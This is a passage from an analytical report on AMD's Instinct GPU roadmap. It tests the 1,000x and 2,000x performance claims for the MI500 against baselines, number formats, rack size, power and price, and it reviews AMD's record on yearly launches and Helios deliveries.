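| Speed on DeepSeek V4 Flash, as xpu.pub reports | 4x to 34x |

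The last row shows that the gain in real work can be much larger than the fourfold gain in peak speed per GPU. xpu.pub places the high end of the range at high speeds per user. This is likely because an eight-GPU server can serve very few people at those speeds, so even a modest output from the newer system is many times the server's.

### The same calculation for the MI500

For the MI500, let N be the number of GPUs in the rack and P the peak speed of each one. Let p be the peak speed of one MI300X. Then:

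ratio = (N × P) / (8 × p)

AMD hasn't published the inputs, so any numbers put into the formula are illustrations, not estimates of what AMD plans. They are still useful, because setting the ratio to 1,000 shows how fast each MI500 would have to be under different assumptions:

P = 8,000 × p / N

Eight MI300X GPUs reach 10.46 petaflops in dense FP16, so a rack 1,000 times as fast would need about 10.5 exaflops, or about 20.9 exaflops if the baseline is dense FP8. The next table divides these totals among three possible numbers of GPUs: 72 (as in Helios), 144 (twice that) and 256 (the number in the SemiAnalysis leak). After AMD's event in July 2026, SemiAnalysis still expected the MI500 to link 256 GPUs across three racks (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026, *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*).

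| GPUs in the rack | Gain per GPU | Speed needed per GPU, FP16 baseline | Speed needed per GPU, FP8 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 111x | 145 petaflops (3.6 × MI455X) | 291 petaflops (7.2 × MI455X) |
| 144 | 56x | 73 petaflops (1.8 × MI455X) | 145 petaflops (3.6 × MI455X) |
| 256 | 31x | 41 petaflops (1.0 × MI455X) | 82 petaflops (2.0 × MI455X) |

The gain per GPU is the same for both baselines because it depends only on the two GPU counts. With 256 GPUs, a 1,000x gain works out to 31x per GPU. That is still a large gain for four years, but part of it comes from the change to a smaller number format.

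With the FP16 baseline in the bottom row, 256 GPUs would need about 41 petaflops each to reach 1,000x, and the MI455X already has 40.3. A system of 256 MI455X GPUs would be about 985 times as fast as the MI300X platform, so AMD could come within 2% of its claim for 2027 without making the chip any faster.

The MI500 will probably be faster than the MI455X, since AMD is unlikely to introduce a new design for little or no gain. If the leak is right and the new chip is about twice as fast as the MI455X, the 1,000x figure fits an FP8 baseline better.

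The most demanding case in the table, with 72 GPUs and an FP8 baseline, is the least believable because each MI500 would have to be 7.2 times as fast as an MI455X. AMD achieved a factor of 4 in the previous generation, and this time it has no newer manufacturing process to help. Either AMD plans a larger domain than Helios has, or it measured against FP16, or both.

Other baselines are less likely. AMD can't have used FP32, because eight MI300X GPUs reach only 1.3 petaflops in that format and Helios would already be about 2,200 times as fast. Sparse FP8 would raise the MI300X platform to 41.8 petaflops. For a 1,000-fold gain, each of 256 GPUs would then need 163 petaflops, four times the speed of an MI455X. AMD also had little reason to pick the baseline that gives its new product the smallest speedup.

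AMD more likely used dense figures than sparse ones for the MI500, since it quotes no sparse FP4 speed for the MI455X and used dense figures on both sides of the 36x claim. If it did count sparse operations for the MI500, the target would be easier to reach. Against a dense FP16 baseline, 144 GPUs with a dense speed of 36 petaflops each would be enough.

### Helios on the same scale

Helios is a useful reference point because AMD has published all its specifications. Its 72 GPUs reach 2,899 petaflops in FP4, about 277 times the MI300X platform's speed in FP16 and 139 times its speed in FP8. To reach 1,000x, an MI500 rack would have to be 3.6 times as fast as Helios if the baseline is FP16, or 7.2 times as fast if it is FP8.

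Each of the Helios ratios is the product of a larger number of GPUs, a faster chip and a smaller number format:

| | FP16 baseline | FP8 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| More GPUs (72 instead of 8) | 9 | 9 |
| Faster GPU, in the same format as the baseline | 3.85 | 7.7 |
| Change from that format to FP4 on the MI455X | 8 | 2 |
| Product | 277 | 139 |

A customer who runs the same FP16 program on both machines gets no benefit from the change of format. For that program, Helios's peak speed is about 35 times that of the old platform, or 3.85 times per GPU.

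Halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed, so going from FP16 to FP4 would normally give a factor of 4 rather than 8. On the MI455X, however, FP8 is four times as fast as FP16, because AMD put much more effort into the smaller formats. Some of the gain attributed to the format therefore comes from chip design. Measured in FP8, the chip improved 7.7-fold, and the change from FP16 to FP4 then accounts for only a factor of 4. Both ways of splitting the total are correct, so there is no single figure for how much of the 277 comes from the chip.

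FP8 is the fairer baseline for the older machine. An MI300X owner whose model works well at four bits could almost certainly run it at eight, and would have no reason to use the slower FP16. A ratio of FP4 to FP16 assumes that the owner needs 16-bit precision on the old machine but not on the new one. This can happen if developers learn to compress the model in the years between, but then part of the gain comes from their work.

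Because the factors multiply, they are easier to compare as doublings. A factor of 277 is about 8.1 doublings. With the FP16 baseline, 3.2 of these come from the number of GPUs, 3 from the number format and 1.9 from the chip. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings. Going from 8 GPUs to 256 would provide five, and the MI455X already provides almost all of the other five when its FP4 speed is compared with the MI300X's FP16 speed.

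### Is it fair to compare a rack with a server?

AMD's *AI Infrastructure, A System-Level Challenge* makes the commercial argument that customers are "no longer evaluating individual GPUs in isolation" but look at the output and efficiency of the complete system. AMD has an interest in that view, since it wants to sell racks, but its product line is consistent with it. AMD's product page describes the MI455X as designed specifically for the Helios rack, and AMD offers a different chip, the MI440X, for eight-GPU servers. A large customer who bought MI300X servers in 2023 and wants AMD's fastest chip in 2026 will in practice buy a rack.

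A stronger technical argument is that a rack of linked GPUs can do more work than the same number of GPUs in separate servers, and that the largest recent models benefit most. Shan and colleagues report that in mixture-of-experts models, the number of experts that process each token has stayed between about 4 and 10, while the total has grown to as many as 512. All the experts take up memory, even though most are idle for any given token.

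Their example is DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 such experts. Each GPU holds 32 of them on an eight-GPU server, but only four when the model is spread over 64 GPUs. This frees memory for the caches of more users. Each expert also receives more tokens at a time, so the GPU uses each parameter it fetches for more calculations. Nvidia reports that spreading a related DeepSeek model over 16 or 32 GPUs, instead of 4 or 8, raised output per GPU by up to 2.28 times. Because this gain is per GPU, it comes from linking the GPUs and not simply from having more of them.

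AMD's measure leaves that benefit out, because a theoretical peak is the sum of the individual GPUs' peaks. Nine separate servers, each with eight MI455X GPUs, would have the same peak as Helios. The factor of 9 in the 277 therefore reflects only the larger number of GPUs, not the links between them. If AMD wants to argue that racks should be compared because they work as one system, it needs to measure tokens per second or training time.

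Owners of Helios also need software to get the benefit. In July 2026, Shan and colleagues found that no level of AMD's software supported spreading experts widely across GPUs on Helios. AMD's engineers had written some of the necessary code but hadn't connected it to the programs that operators use to serve models. Shan and colleagues expected the technique to work once AMD made that connection.

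Smaller models have less need for a rack. Chen and colleagues judged that eight-GPU MI355X servers could compete with Nvidia's eight-GPU servers on small and medium models, relative to the total cost of buying and running them. They expected Nvidia's 72-GPU rack to win on the largest models. An operator of small models could reasonably ignore domain size and consider only what each GPU contributes.

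The main objection to AMD's comparison is that the two machines differ so much in size. A customer in 2023 could buy more than one MI300X server. Chen and colleagues mention that the AI company xAI put eight servers of Nvidia H100 GPUs, 64 GPUs in all, into each of its racks. If a customer packed MI300X servers as densely, comparing rack with rack would reduce 1,000x to 125x. The older rack would not be a single scale-up domain, but that would not affect its peak performance.

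Comparing single GPUs only partly solves this problem, because GPUs have grown too. Shan and colleagues put the MI455X at 3,470 square millimeters of logic silicon, by far the most in any single package on the market. AMD could raise the speed per GPU without improving the silicon, by putting twice as much of it in one package and calling that one GPU. Speed per watt or per dollar is harder to inflate this way.

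### Per kilowatt

A Helios rack draws 225 to 245 kilowatts and delivers about 12 petaflops of FP4 per kilowatt. The eight GPUs of an MI300X platform together draw 6 kilowatts and deliver 1.7 petaflops of FP16 per kilowatt. The 277-fold gain in speed is therefore a gain of about 7 times for the same power.

This slightly understates Helios's gain, because the 6 kilowatts exclude the rest of the older server. Assuming that server's processors, fans and other parts drew another 4 kilowatts, the gain would be about 12 times. With an FP8 baseline, the range would be roughly 3.5 to 6 times.

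Peak comparisons between systems are a poor measure of efficiency. Suppose AMD linked 256 MI455X GPUs and the power per GPU stayed the same. By the same method, the system would draw about 840 kilowatts. Its peak speed would be 985 times that of the MI300X platform, up from 277 times for Helios, but its performance per kilowatt would still be only about 7 times as high. A data center with a fixed power supply would therefore get no more computing from it than from Helios.

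Linking GPUs also uses some power. Shan and colleagues report that Helios needs more than 550 retimers, chips that restore weakened signals, on the connections between its GPUs and switches. A useful figure for the MI500 would have to include the power used by such parts, the switches and the rack's cooling equipment, and use the speed that the rack can sustain at that power.

### Per dollar

*AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives the price of a Helios rack as $5 million to $5.5 million, or about $1,700 to $1,900 per petaflop of peak FP4.

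The gain per dollar depends just as much on the price of the older server. If an MI300X server costs $250,000, one Helios rack costs as much as 20 to 22 of them. The 277-fold gain would then shrink to about 13-fold per dollar, or half that with an FP8 baseline. A buyer would need to use the actual price at the time of purchase. In June 2025, according to Chen and colleagues, renting an MI300X cost about $3 an hour from smaller cloud companies and $1.99 from AMD's own new service. At the lower price, the old chip delivers about 50% more performance per dollar.

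At the Helios launch, AMD claimed up to 30% more tokens per dollar than a competing Nvidia rack, and it gave more detail than it has for the MI500. The footnote specifies the model (Kimi K2 Thinking) and the text lengths (32,000 tokens in and 8,000 out). It combines results for low, medium and high speeds per user and uses a projected hourly price for the GPUs. These are AMD's own estimates, and a different model or price could change the result. But customers can see most of the assumptions and replace them, which they can't do with the MI500 footnote.

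The largest customers may pay far less than the list price. Shan and colleagues calculate that, under their agreements with AMD, OpenAI and Meta could receive AMD stock worth close to 105% of what they spend if they buy enough hardware and the share price reaches $600. The cost per token would then be practically negative, making the gain per dollar meaningless. Anyone quoting a gain per dollar for the MI500 would have to specify which customer's price they used.

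## Why did the claim become "more than 2,000 times" in July 2026?

On 23 July 2026, at AMD's Advancing AI event in San Francisco, Lisa Su said the MI500 would put AMD on track for "more than two thousand times higher inference throughput in just four years". This figure compares tokens per second, whereas the January figure of 1,000x compared peak theoretical speeds, so the new figure isn't the old one doubled, and both could be true of the same machine.

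The quotation follows Futuriom's *AMD Highlights Solutions for Agentic AI at Conference* (2026), and a machine-generated transcript of the keynote, *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), has the same words. Futuriom attributes the gain to the MI600, planned for 2028, but in the transcript Su is talking about the MI500. AMD's slide supports the transcript, as it shows the MI500 series at the end of the chart and has the label ">2,000X Increase in 4 Years".

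### What AMD disclosed

AMD left the number out of its press release that day, promising only "leadership performance" for the MI500. The slide shows the MI355X, the MI455X and the MI500 but doesn't name the product at the start of the four years. Four years before a 2027 launch is 2023, so the baseline is presumably the MI300X again.

Neither the slide nor Su's remarks include the AI model, the length of the texts, the response speed or the number of GPUs on each side. If AMD again compared a rack with an eight-GPU server, and the rack has the 256 GPUs reported in the SemiAnalysis leak, the gain per GPU is about 63x. If AMD compared one GPU with another, the gain per GPU is 2,000x.

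Su didn't explain the change of measure when she gave the figure. One likely reason is that AMD's customers now use more of their computing power for inference. In June 2025, Su predicted that inference would grow by more than 80% a year and become the largest driver of AI computing, according to a transcript from AMD (2025). In the 2026 keynote, she estimated that inference would use about 60% of the world's AI computing capacity that year. Throughput is closer than peak speed to what those customers pay for. Comparing throughput also tends to produce larger multiples, as AMD's figures for the MI455X show.

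### The MI455X: 4 times the peak, up to 34 times the throughput

In July, AMD said that the MI455X delivers 34 times the token throughput of the MI355X, with four times the peak FP4 speed. A chart in the keynote showed values of 4x, 15x and 34x, so the press release used the highest. AMD's Helios brochure lists a tenfold gain, which is between the 4x and 15x values.

AMD describes the test in endnote MI400-020. Its Performance Labs ran DeepSeek V4 Flash with FP4 serving in July 2026 and compared the two GPUs at high, medium and low "interactivity", the number of tokens per second each user receives. The results come from "measurements and calculations", and AMD doesn't specify which parts it calculated. It also omits the text lengths, the software versions and the number of GPUs used together.

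AMD almost certainly means throughput per GPU, although Su described the 34x on stage as a gain for Helios. If AMD were comparing a 72-GPU rack with an eight-GPU server, the rack would have nine times as many GPUs but, at the lowest value, only four times the throughput. Each new GPU would then be less than half as fast as an old one.

No single part of the MI455X improved by close to 34x. The table combines AMD's specifications with measurements from its keynote slides. ServeTheHome reported that AMD also showed some of these at the Hot Chips 2026 conference.

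| From the MI355X to the MI455X | Gain |
|---|---|
| FP4 arithmetic, peak | 4x |
| FP4 arithmetic, measured | 3.3x |
| Memory bandwidth, peak | 2.9x |
| Attention step while generating text, measured | 3.8x |
| Links inside the scale-up domain, measured | 3.5x |
| Links to the outside network | 2x |
| Memory capacity | 1.5x |
| GPUs in a scale-up domain | 9x |

In the attention step, the model reads its cache of the text so far. AMD measured 20 TB/s for this step on the MI455X, or 86% of the chip's peak bandwidth. A gain of 3.8x implies about 5.3 TB/s on the MI355X, only 66% of its peak. The new chip has more bandwidth and uses a larger share of it, but the 3.8x gain is still far below 34x.

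### How a threefold gain in bandwidth can become a thirtyfold gain in throughput

The rest of the gain depends largely on how fast each user's reply has to arrive. To produce the next token for all its users, a GPU reads its share of the model's parameters once, plus each user's cache. The parameters are a fixed cost that it pays again for every token. Only the bandwidth that remains can serve users:

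throughput per GPU = (bandwidth − speed per user × size of parameters) / size of one user's cache

This simplified formula covers only memory traffic. A hypothetical model with 400 GB of parameters, spread evenly over eight GPUs, puts 50 GB on each. For every user to receive 150 tokens per second, each GPU has to read its 50 GB 150 times a second, which takes 7.5 TB/s. That leaves 0.5 TB/s for the users' caches on an MI355X, which has 8 TB/s, and 15.8 TB/s on an MI455X, which has 23.3 TB/s. The MI455X can therefore serve about 32 times as many users at that speed with only 2.9 times the bandwidth.

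The next table repeats the calculation for other speeds and for the same model spread over 72 GPUs. It shows the bandwidth per GPU left for caches, with the gain over the MI355X in parentheses.

| Tokens per second for each user | MI355X, 8 GPUs | MI455X, 8 GPUs | MI455X, 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.0 TB/s | 20.3 TB/s (4.1x) | 23.0 TB/s (4.6x) |
| 120 | 2.0 TB/s | 17.3 TB/s (8.7x) | 22.6 TB/s (11x) |
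| 150 | 0.5 TB/s | 15.8 TB/s (32x) | 22.5 TB/s (45x) |

At 160 tokens per second, the MI355X would have no memory bandwidth left for reading caches, and the ratio would be infinite. Whoever picks the response speed can therefore make an "up to" throughput figure almost as large as they like by moving closer to the older chip's limit. Real systems don't follow the formula exactly. For example, a mixture-of-experts model with few users doesn't need all its experts for every token, so the older chip would read less than the formula assumes.

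Memory capacity has a similar effect. An AMD slide quotes Clem Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, saying the MI455X's 432 GB "handles 3x more concurrent users". If the comparison is with the MI355X, which has 288 GB, memory grew only 1.5-fold. But if the model's parameters take up 216 GB on either chip, the space left for caches triples from 72 GB to 216 GB.

Throughput depends strongly on response speed, even on the same hardware. In InferenceX, an independent public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, an MI355X running DeepSeek V4 in FP4 processed 67,322 tokens per second with about 292 simultaneous requests, 19,181 with about 41, and 5,842 with about 10. Each user gets faster replies when fewer requests run at once, but going from about 292 requests to about 10 reduced the chip's throughput by more than 90%.

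AMD makes the same point in a post about the MI355X, writing that "the important question is not peak tokens per second alone" but the throughput a system can deliver at the interactivity users expect. AMD didn't give the interactivity level for its 2,000x claim.

### What the larger scale-up domain adds

In the table above, moving from 8 to 72 GPUs helps because each GPU has fewer parameters to read. An owner of MI355X servers could in principle spread the model over nine of them, but each GPU can send only 50 GB/s to other servers, compared with 1.8 TB/s inside a Helios rack. This 36-fold gap is the only hardware difference between the two systems as large as AMD's throughput claim.

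Mixture-of-experts models leave very little time for each transfer between GPUs. At 150 tokens per second, the system has 6.7 milliseconds to produce each token. If the model has 60 layers with experts, the GPUs must make 120 transfers per token, one to the experts and one back for each layer. That leaves at most 56 microseconds per transfer, even if the arithmetic took no time. In that time, an MI355X can send less than 3 megabytes to another server, and an MI455X can send about 100 megabytes within its rack.

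It's unclear how much this benefit contributed to AMD's 34x, because AMD's public software couldn't yet spread experts widely on Helios in July. The setups that Shan and colleagues found for two larger DeepSeek models used only a small group of GPUs. AMD may have used unreleased code or calculated this benefit instead of measuring it. The MI455X may also have reached 34x without wide spreading, because the response speed alone can produce a ratio that large.

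### Where in the range is the 34x?

Su and xpu.pub give opposite accounts of when the gain is largest. According to the transcript, Su said the gain is 4x at lower concurrency (fewer simultaneous requests) and up to 34x at the highest. xpu.pub puts the largest gain at higher token rates per user, which normally go with fewer simultaneous requests. AMD's endnote lists the three levels of interactivity but doesn't match them to the three multiples.

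xpu.pub's version is more plausible. With many users and slow replies, both chips come close to their limits in arithmetic and memory bandwidth, where the MI455X is about three to four times as fast. That matches the low end of AMD's range, and the calculation above gives the largest ratios for fast replies. Su's version could still be right if the MI355X ran out of memory for caches when many people used it at once.

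If xpu.pub is right, a company that processes documents overnight, with no one waiting for a reply, should expect a gain of around 4x. The 34x gain would apply to services that sell very fast replies, which the older servers could barely offer.

AMD claims a cost per token up to 18 times lower. If that figure and the 34x come from the same test point, AMD assumed that an hour on the new GPU costs about 1.9 times as much as an hour on the old one.

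### Software can produce a gain of the same size

SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* tracks one model on MI355X servers from 25 April to 21 May 2026. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. In the first test, which used FP8, each GPU produced about 67 tokens per second. After 26 days of software work and a switch to FP4, each GPU produced about 2,256 tokens per second.

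That is 34 times as many, coincidentally the same multiple AMD claims for its new GPU. SemiAnalysis puts the improvement at 110.5x, presumably by comparing the two software versions at a different response speed. The first version was a very early one, so most of the gain came from fixing its poor performance. A company that wants a large multiple can get one by testing the old chip with similarly early software.

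Mature software still improves, though more slowly. AMD reports that an eight-GPU MI355X server ran three models an average of 3.3 times as fast with a preview of its ROCm.ai software as with ROCm 7.0. The endnote to that claim lists the software version for each model on both sides of the comparison, which MI400-020 does not.

How operators divide the work also matters. They can process prompts, which takes mostly arithmetic, on one group of GPUs and generate replies, which takes mostly memory bandwidth, on another. The prompt's cache then has to move between the groups, and Shan and colleagues estimate its size at about 290 megabytes for an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek-R1. They found that splitting the work this way raised that model's throughput on AMD hardware by two to three times at the same response speed, but in many other cases it helped little or made things worse.

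The older side of the 2,000x comparison therefore depends on whether AMD tested the MI300X with software from 2023 or 2026.

### Why AMD's 35x and 34x can't be multiplied

AMD had made a similar claim one generation earlier. In June 2025, the market research firm IDC reported AMD's promise that the MI350 series would deliver up to 4 times the computing power and up to 35 times the inference performance of the MI300 series. The fourfold gain fits a comparison of the MI355X in FP4 with the MI300X in FP8, which gives 3.9x. Both chips work in groups of eight, so a larger scale-up domain can't have contributed to the 35x. Memory bandwidth rose only 1.5-fold, although FP4 also halves the bytes the chip has to read for the parameters.

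A customer can multiply the gains from two upgrades only if both were measured on the same model at the same response speed. The 35x and 34x figures are each the best result from a separate test, so customers may not get their product of 1,190x, which is about 60% of 2,000x. For example, suppose one service gained 35x from the first upgrade and 4x from the second, while another gained 4x and then 34x. Their total gains would be 140x and 136x.

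AMD's own statements don't fit such a multiplication either. If the first two steps gave 1,190x, the MI500 would need to be only 1.7 times as fast as the MI455X to reach 2,000x, yet Su called the MI500 the largest generational leap in the history of Instinct. If she meant a best case above 35x, multiplying all three steps would give more than 41,000x, about twenty times AMD's claim.

AMD may instead have used the same workload for all the generations. Three equal gains of 12.6x would multiply to 2,000x, so if the MI500's gain over the MI455X is the largest of the three, it would have to be at least 12.6x. That would be demanding, but less extreme than 34x and close to the tenfold gain in the Helios brochure.

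### Independent tests

Outsiders have tested the MI355X fairly widely. Principled Technologies' *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* (2026) reviews results that companies submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark with common rules. Five AMD partners submitted MI355X results, all within 3.5% of AMD's own. This is good evidence that customers can reproduce AMD's figures when AMD publishes the test conditions.

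In the same review, servers in a group of eleven ran at an average of 92% of the speed of a single server running alone. The test used Llama 2 70B, which is small enough to fit on one MI355X, so the servers had little need to exchange data while generating text. The result doesn't show how well AMD's older systems handle a model that spans several servers, which is where Helios should have its largest advantage.

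Most of the evidence for Helios at launch came from AMD. Su told the audience that AMD had "tested Helios over a full range of workloads" and found it 10 to 15% faster on average than the competition. In its post on the rack, AMD says its throughput comparison with Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack comes from "modelling", including the figures for Nvidia's rack. TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy*, a market analysis, treats AMD's related claim of 30% more tokens per dollar as "directional" until someone benchmarks the systems in production.

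Shan and colleagues report that AMD had aimed to start nightly public tests of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, on the MI455X by the July event. AMD missed that date and moved the target to October 2026, though it was trying to finish sooner. These tests mainly catch software errors, but outsiders need working public software to make speed measurements that others can repeat.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has run hardware tests of this kind since June 2026. Its *Inference Serving Configurations* lists the model, number format, software, division of work among GPUs and full launch command for each test. For example, an entry for Nvidia's Vera Rubin describes eight GPUs running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with four processing prompts and four generating replies.

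Checking the 2,000x claim would require this information for both the MI500 and the MI300X. The MI300X information may also be hard to find, because SemiAnalysis' comparison of the MI300X and MI355X on DeepSeek V4 in FP4 has no results for the MI300X.

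## Has AMD kept to one new generation a year, and will the MI500 arrive in 2027?

AMD has launched a new Instinct GPU in every calendar year since 2023, though the 2024 launch was a refresh of the previous chip. Most customers have had to wait some months after each launch to get hardware in quantity. Based on this record, AMD will probably launch the MI500 in 2027, but most deliveries may not come until 2028.

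### From the first commitment to 2030

AMD committed to a yearly schedule in June 2024, at the Computex trade show in Taipei. It promised the MI325X for the fourth quarter of that year, the MI350 series for 2025 and the MI400 series for 2026. Its earlier pace was slower, with the MI300X arriving two years after AMD's previous flagship data-center GPU, the MI250X, came out in November 2021.

AMD named the MI500 as its 2027 product in June 2025, when it launched the MI350 series. That November it told investors that it was delivering products on an "annual cadence" and planned to launch the MI500 in 2027. It still gave 2027 as the date at CES in January 2026 and again in July, but it gave only the year each time. For Helios, AMD had narrowed the date to the third quarter of 2026 about eight months before its launch.

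In July 2026, AMD extended the yearly schedule through 2030. The MI600 series is due in 2028, and a rack called Helios 600 will combine it with "Ferrara" CPUs and two new networking chips, "Palma" and "Levanzo". AMD didn't name a GPU for 2029 or 2030 in the announcement.

When AMD calls its schedule annual, it doesn't necessarily mean a new design every year. The company uses the term for CPUs as well as GPUs, but its new CPU core designs are two years apart, with Zen 6 in 2026, Zen 7 in 2028 and Zen 8 in 2030. The CPU for the 2027 rack is another Zen 6 model. AMD has promised a new design, CDNA 6, for the MI500, but it could release a refresh of an existing design in a later year and still call the schedule annual.

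### Launches and deliveries

The table follows AMD's own statements about each product.

| | Design | Promised for | Launch | First shipments | Larger volumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | CDNA 3 | Q4 2023 | 6 December 2023 | Q4 2023 | First half of 2024 |
| MI325X | CDNA 3 | Q4 2024 | 10 October 2024 | Q4 2024 | Partners' systems from Q1 2025 |
| MI350 series | CDNA 4 | 2025 | 12 June 2025 | Mid-2025 | Second half of 2025 |
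| MI400 series (MI455X) | CDNA 5 | 2026, with Helios in Q3 | 23 July 2026 | Q3 2026 | GPUs in Q3 2026, more racks from Q4 |
| MI500 series | CDNA 6 | 2027 | | | |

AMD's launches came 10, 8 and 13 months apart. Counting only new designs, AMD took 18 months to go from CDNA 3 to CDNA 4 and 13 months to go from CDNA 4 to CDNA 5. It has therefore moved from one new design to the next in about a year only once.

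The MI325X had the same arithmetic speed as the MI300X, with more and faster memory. AMD launched it on schedule, but with 256 GB of memory instead of the 288 GB it had announced in June 2024. A list of launch dates doesn't show this reduction, which would have been a problem for a buyer who had planned to fit a model into the larger memory.

AMD shipped the MI350 series earlier than it had promised. It had narrowed the date to the second half of 2025, then moved production shipments forward to the middle of the year. In November 2025, AMD called the series the fastest-ramping product in its history, a description it had also used for the MI300 series in 2024.

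A generation also continues to roll out after its launch date. AMD introduced the MI350P, a CDNA 4 card for ordinary servers, 13 months after the first MI350 models and on the same day as the MI455X. The MI430X, the MI400-series chip for scientific computing, has an even longer schedule. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee expects to receive Discovery, a supercomputer based on the chip, in 2028, the year AMD plans to launch the MI600.

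### Where Helios stands

Helios is the best available test of whether AMD can deliver the MI500 on time, because it is the company's first rack-scale system. In February 2026, SemiAnalysis predicted that AMD would produce only engineering samples and small numbers of Helios racks in the second half of the year, with mass production in the second quarter of 2027. AMD disputed this and said Helios was on target for the second half of 2026.

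At the July launch, Lisa Su said that Helios was "in full production" and that shipments would start at the end of the third quarter, according to *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (The Straits Times, 2026). AMD appears to have met that date. *AMD expands server CPU ambitions* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that AMD's earnings call in early November highlighted the first revenue shipments of Helios systems, which are sales rather than samples sent out for testing.

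Su also said on that call that AMD had started shipping the MI455X "in volume" during the third quarter, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). She said Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online and were running their latest models on them. She expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, when HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and other manufacturers would begin shipping systems.

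Her phrase "in volume" refers to the GPUs, and she spoke only of "first" racks. A Korean report on the results, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026), cites Reuters as saying that Meta was still testing early systems. In November 2025, AMD told investors that it expected Helios to be available in the third quarter of 2026. It was available then to a few very large customers, but those who buy from server manufacturers had to wait until at least the fourth quarter.

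AMD expects revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $13.4 billion in the third, 박 reports. If Helios accounted for the whole increase, at the reported price of $5 million to $5.5 million per rack, AMD would sell roughly 700 more racks than in the previous quarter, containing about 50,000 GPUs. The true number could be lower, because sales of AMD's new server CPUs are also growing, or higher, if falling sales of older GPUs offset some of the growth in Helios sales.

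Several hundred racks would be more than a trial run, so SemiAnalysis was probably too pessimistic about 2026. Its forecast for mass production is harder to judge because AMD's plans for 2027 are much larger. An analyst on the November call put planned 2027 deployments of AMD hardware at roughly 3 gigawatts. If that were all Helios, AMD and its partners would have to deliver 12,000 to 13,000 racks, or about 250 a week.

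### Orders placed years ahead

Prickett Morgan quotes an industry saying, "Customers don't buy products, they buy roadmaps," and adds that customers have to believe in those roadmaps. The saying is almost literally true for AMD's largest customers, because their agreements last longer than any one GPU stays the newest.

| Customer | Size of the agreement | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 |
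| Meta | Up to 6 gigawatts | Second half of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Up to 2 gigawatts | First half of 2027 |

OpenAI's October 2025 agreement covers several generations, starting with the MI455X generation. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's Sachin Katti said at the July event that the company also plans to use the MI500. The three agreements total up to 14 gigawatts. At 3 gigawatts a year, AMD would need more than four years to deliver that, and much of the hardware would therefore have to come from the MI500 and later generations.

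A yearly schedule helps these buyers because securing land and a power connection and then building a site takes them longer than AMD takes to release its next GPU. One gigawatt is enough for about 4,100 to 4,400 Helios racks, which would cost $20 billion to $24 billion at the reported price. A company planning such a site for 2028 needs to know roughly what AMD will sell that year, how much power each rack will draw and how the cooling will work. If power is the fixed limit, it will also want the most efficient generation available when the building opens.

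AMD gets early notice of demand in return. Su told analysts that the company knows "where the GPUs are going", down to the individual data center, and that it had planned the 2027 deployments jointly with customers, so AMD can reserve manufacturing capacity and memory long before the product is finished. A yearly schedule also helps AMD keep pace with Nvidia, which releases new data-center GPUs about as often. And a disappointing generation does less damage if its replacement is only a year away.

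AMD gave some of these buyers a financial reason to sign, so the orders are weaker evidence of customers' confidence than their size suggests. OpenAI has rights to up to roughly 10% of AMD's stock, and Meta has a similar arrangement. AMD also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as part of their deal. The accounting for customers' share rights was one of the main topics of the November call, according to a Chinese financial report, 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

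### What a yearly schedule costs

AMD has to work on several generations at once. In late 2026 it is selling CDNA 4 products and increasing production of CDNA 5, while its engineers prepare CDNA 6 for 2027 and the MI600 for 2028. A large GPU takes several years to design, so the MI500 team has to settle its chip's main features before seeing how the MI455X performs in customers' data centers. If Helios has a weakness that appears only with thousands of racks in use, AMD may find out too late to correct it in Helios 500.

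Software adds to the work. The fastest AI programs are written for the details of a particular chip, and customers still expect improvements on the GPUs they already own. AMD said in July that widely used AI software such as PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang already ran on the MI455X, but that doesn't mean it ran well, and Helios still lacked support then for spreading a model's experts widely across its GPUs. AMD has to restart this work with each new generation, and has only about a year before the next one.

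AI may reduce the work of tuning software for new designs. AMD and Anthropic plan to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to speed up development of AMD's GPU software. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, said at AMD's July event that Claude had set up AMD's AI servers on its own over a weekend, The Straits Times reported. Brown was speaking as a new business partner of the host, and setting up servers is a smaller task than tuning programs for a new design. But if AI models can do more of that tuning, AMD's smaller software workforce will be less of a disadvantage against Nvidia.

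Supply problems could be harder to fix. Su said AMD was working with suppliers to secure wafers, substrates, advanced packaging and memory, and 东方财富网 lists supply bottlenecks among the call's main topics. Each Helios rack has 864 stacks of HBM4 memory, so 3 gigawatts of Helios would need about 11 million stacks. AMD also wants HBM4E that same year for the first MI500s. The MI500 and the GPUs in Helios both use 2nm silicon, as do AMD's new server CPUs, so the MI500 will compete for some supplies with the products that bring in most of AMD's revenue.

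Those products matter a great deal to AMD's finances. AMD's results for the first three quarters of 2026 and its forecast for the fourth add up to about $52 billion in revenue for the year. Su expects growth of more than 80% in 2027, which would mean at least $94 billion, and AMD expects about 80% of it to come from data-center chips. If AMD had to choose between delivering Helios on schedule and launching the MI500 a quarter earlier, it would have good reason to favor Helios.

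Yearly releases also make customers' hardware age faster. Suppose each generation halves the cost of producing a token, and a company writes off its racks evenly over five years. After two years, the company would still value the racks at 60% of their purchase price, while a competitor with the newest hardware could produce tokens at a quarter of the cost. This matters less while computing power is scarce, because there is demand even for old GPUs. If supply caught up with demand, owners of older GPUs might have to cut prices sharply.

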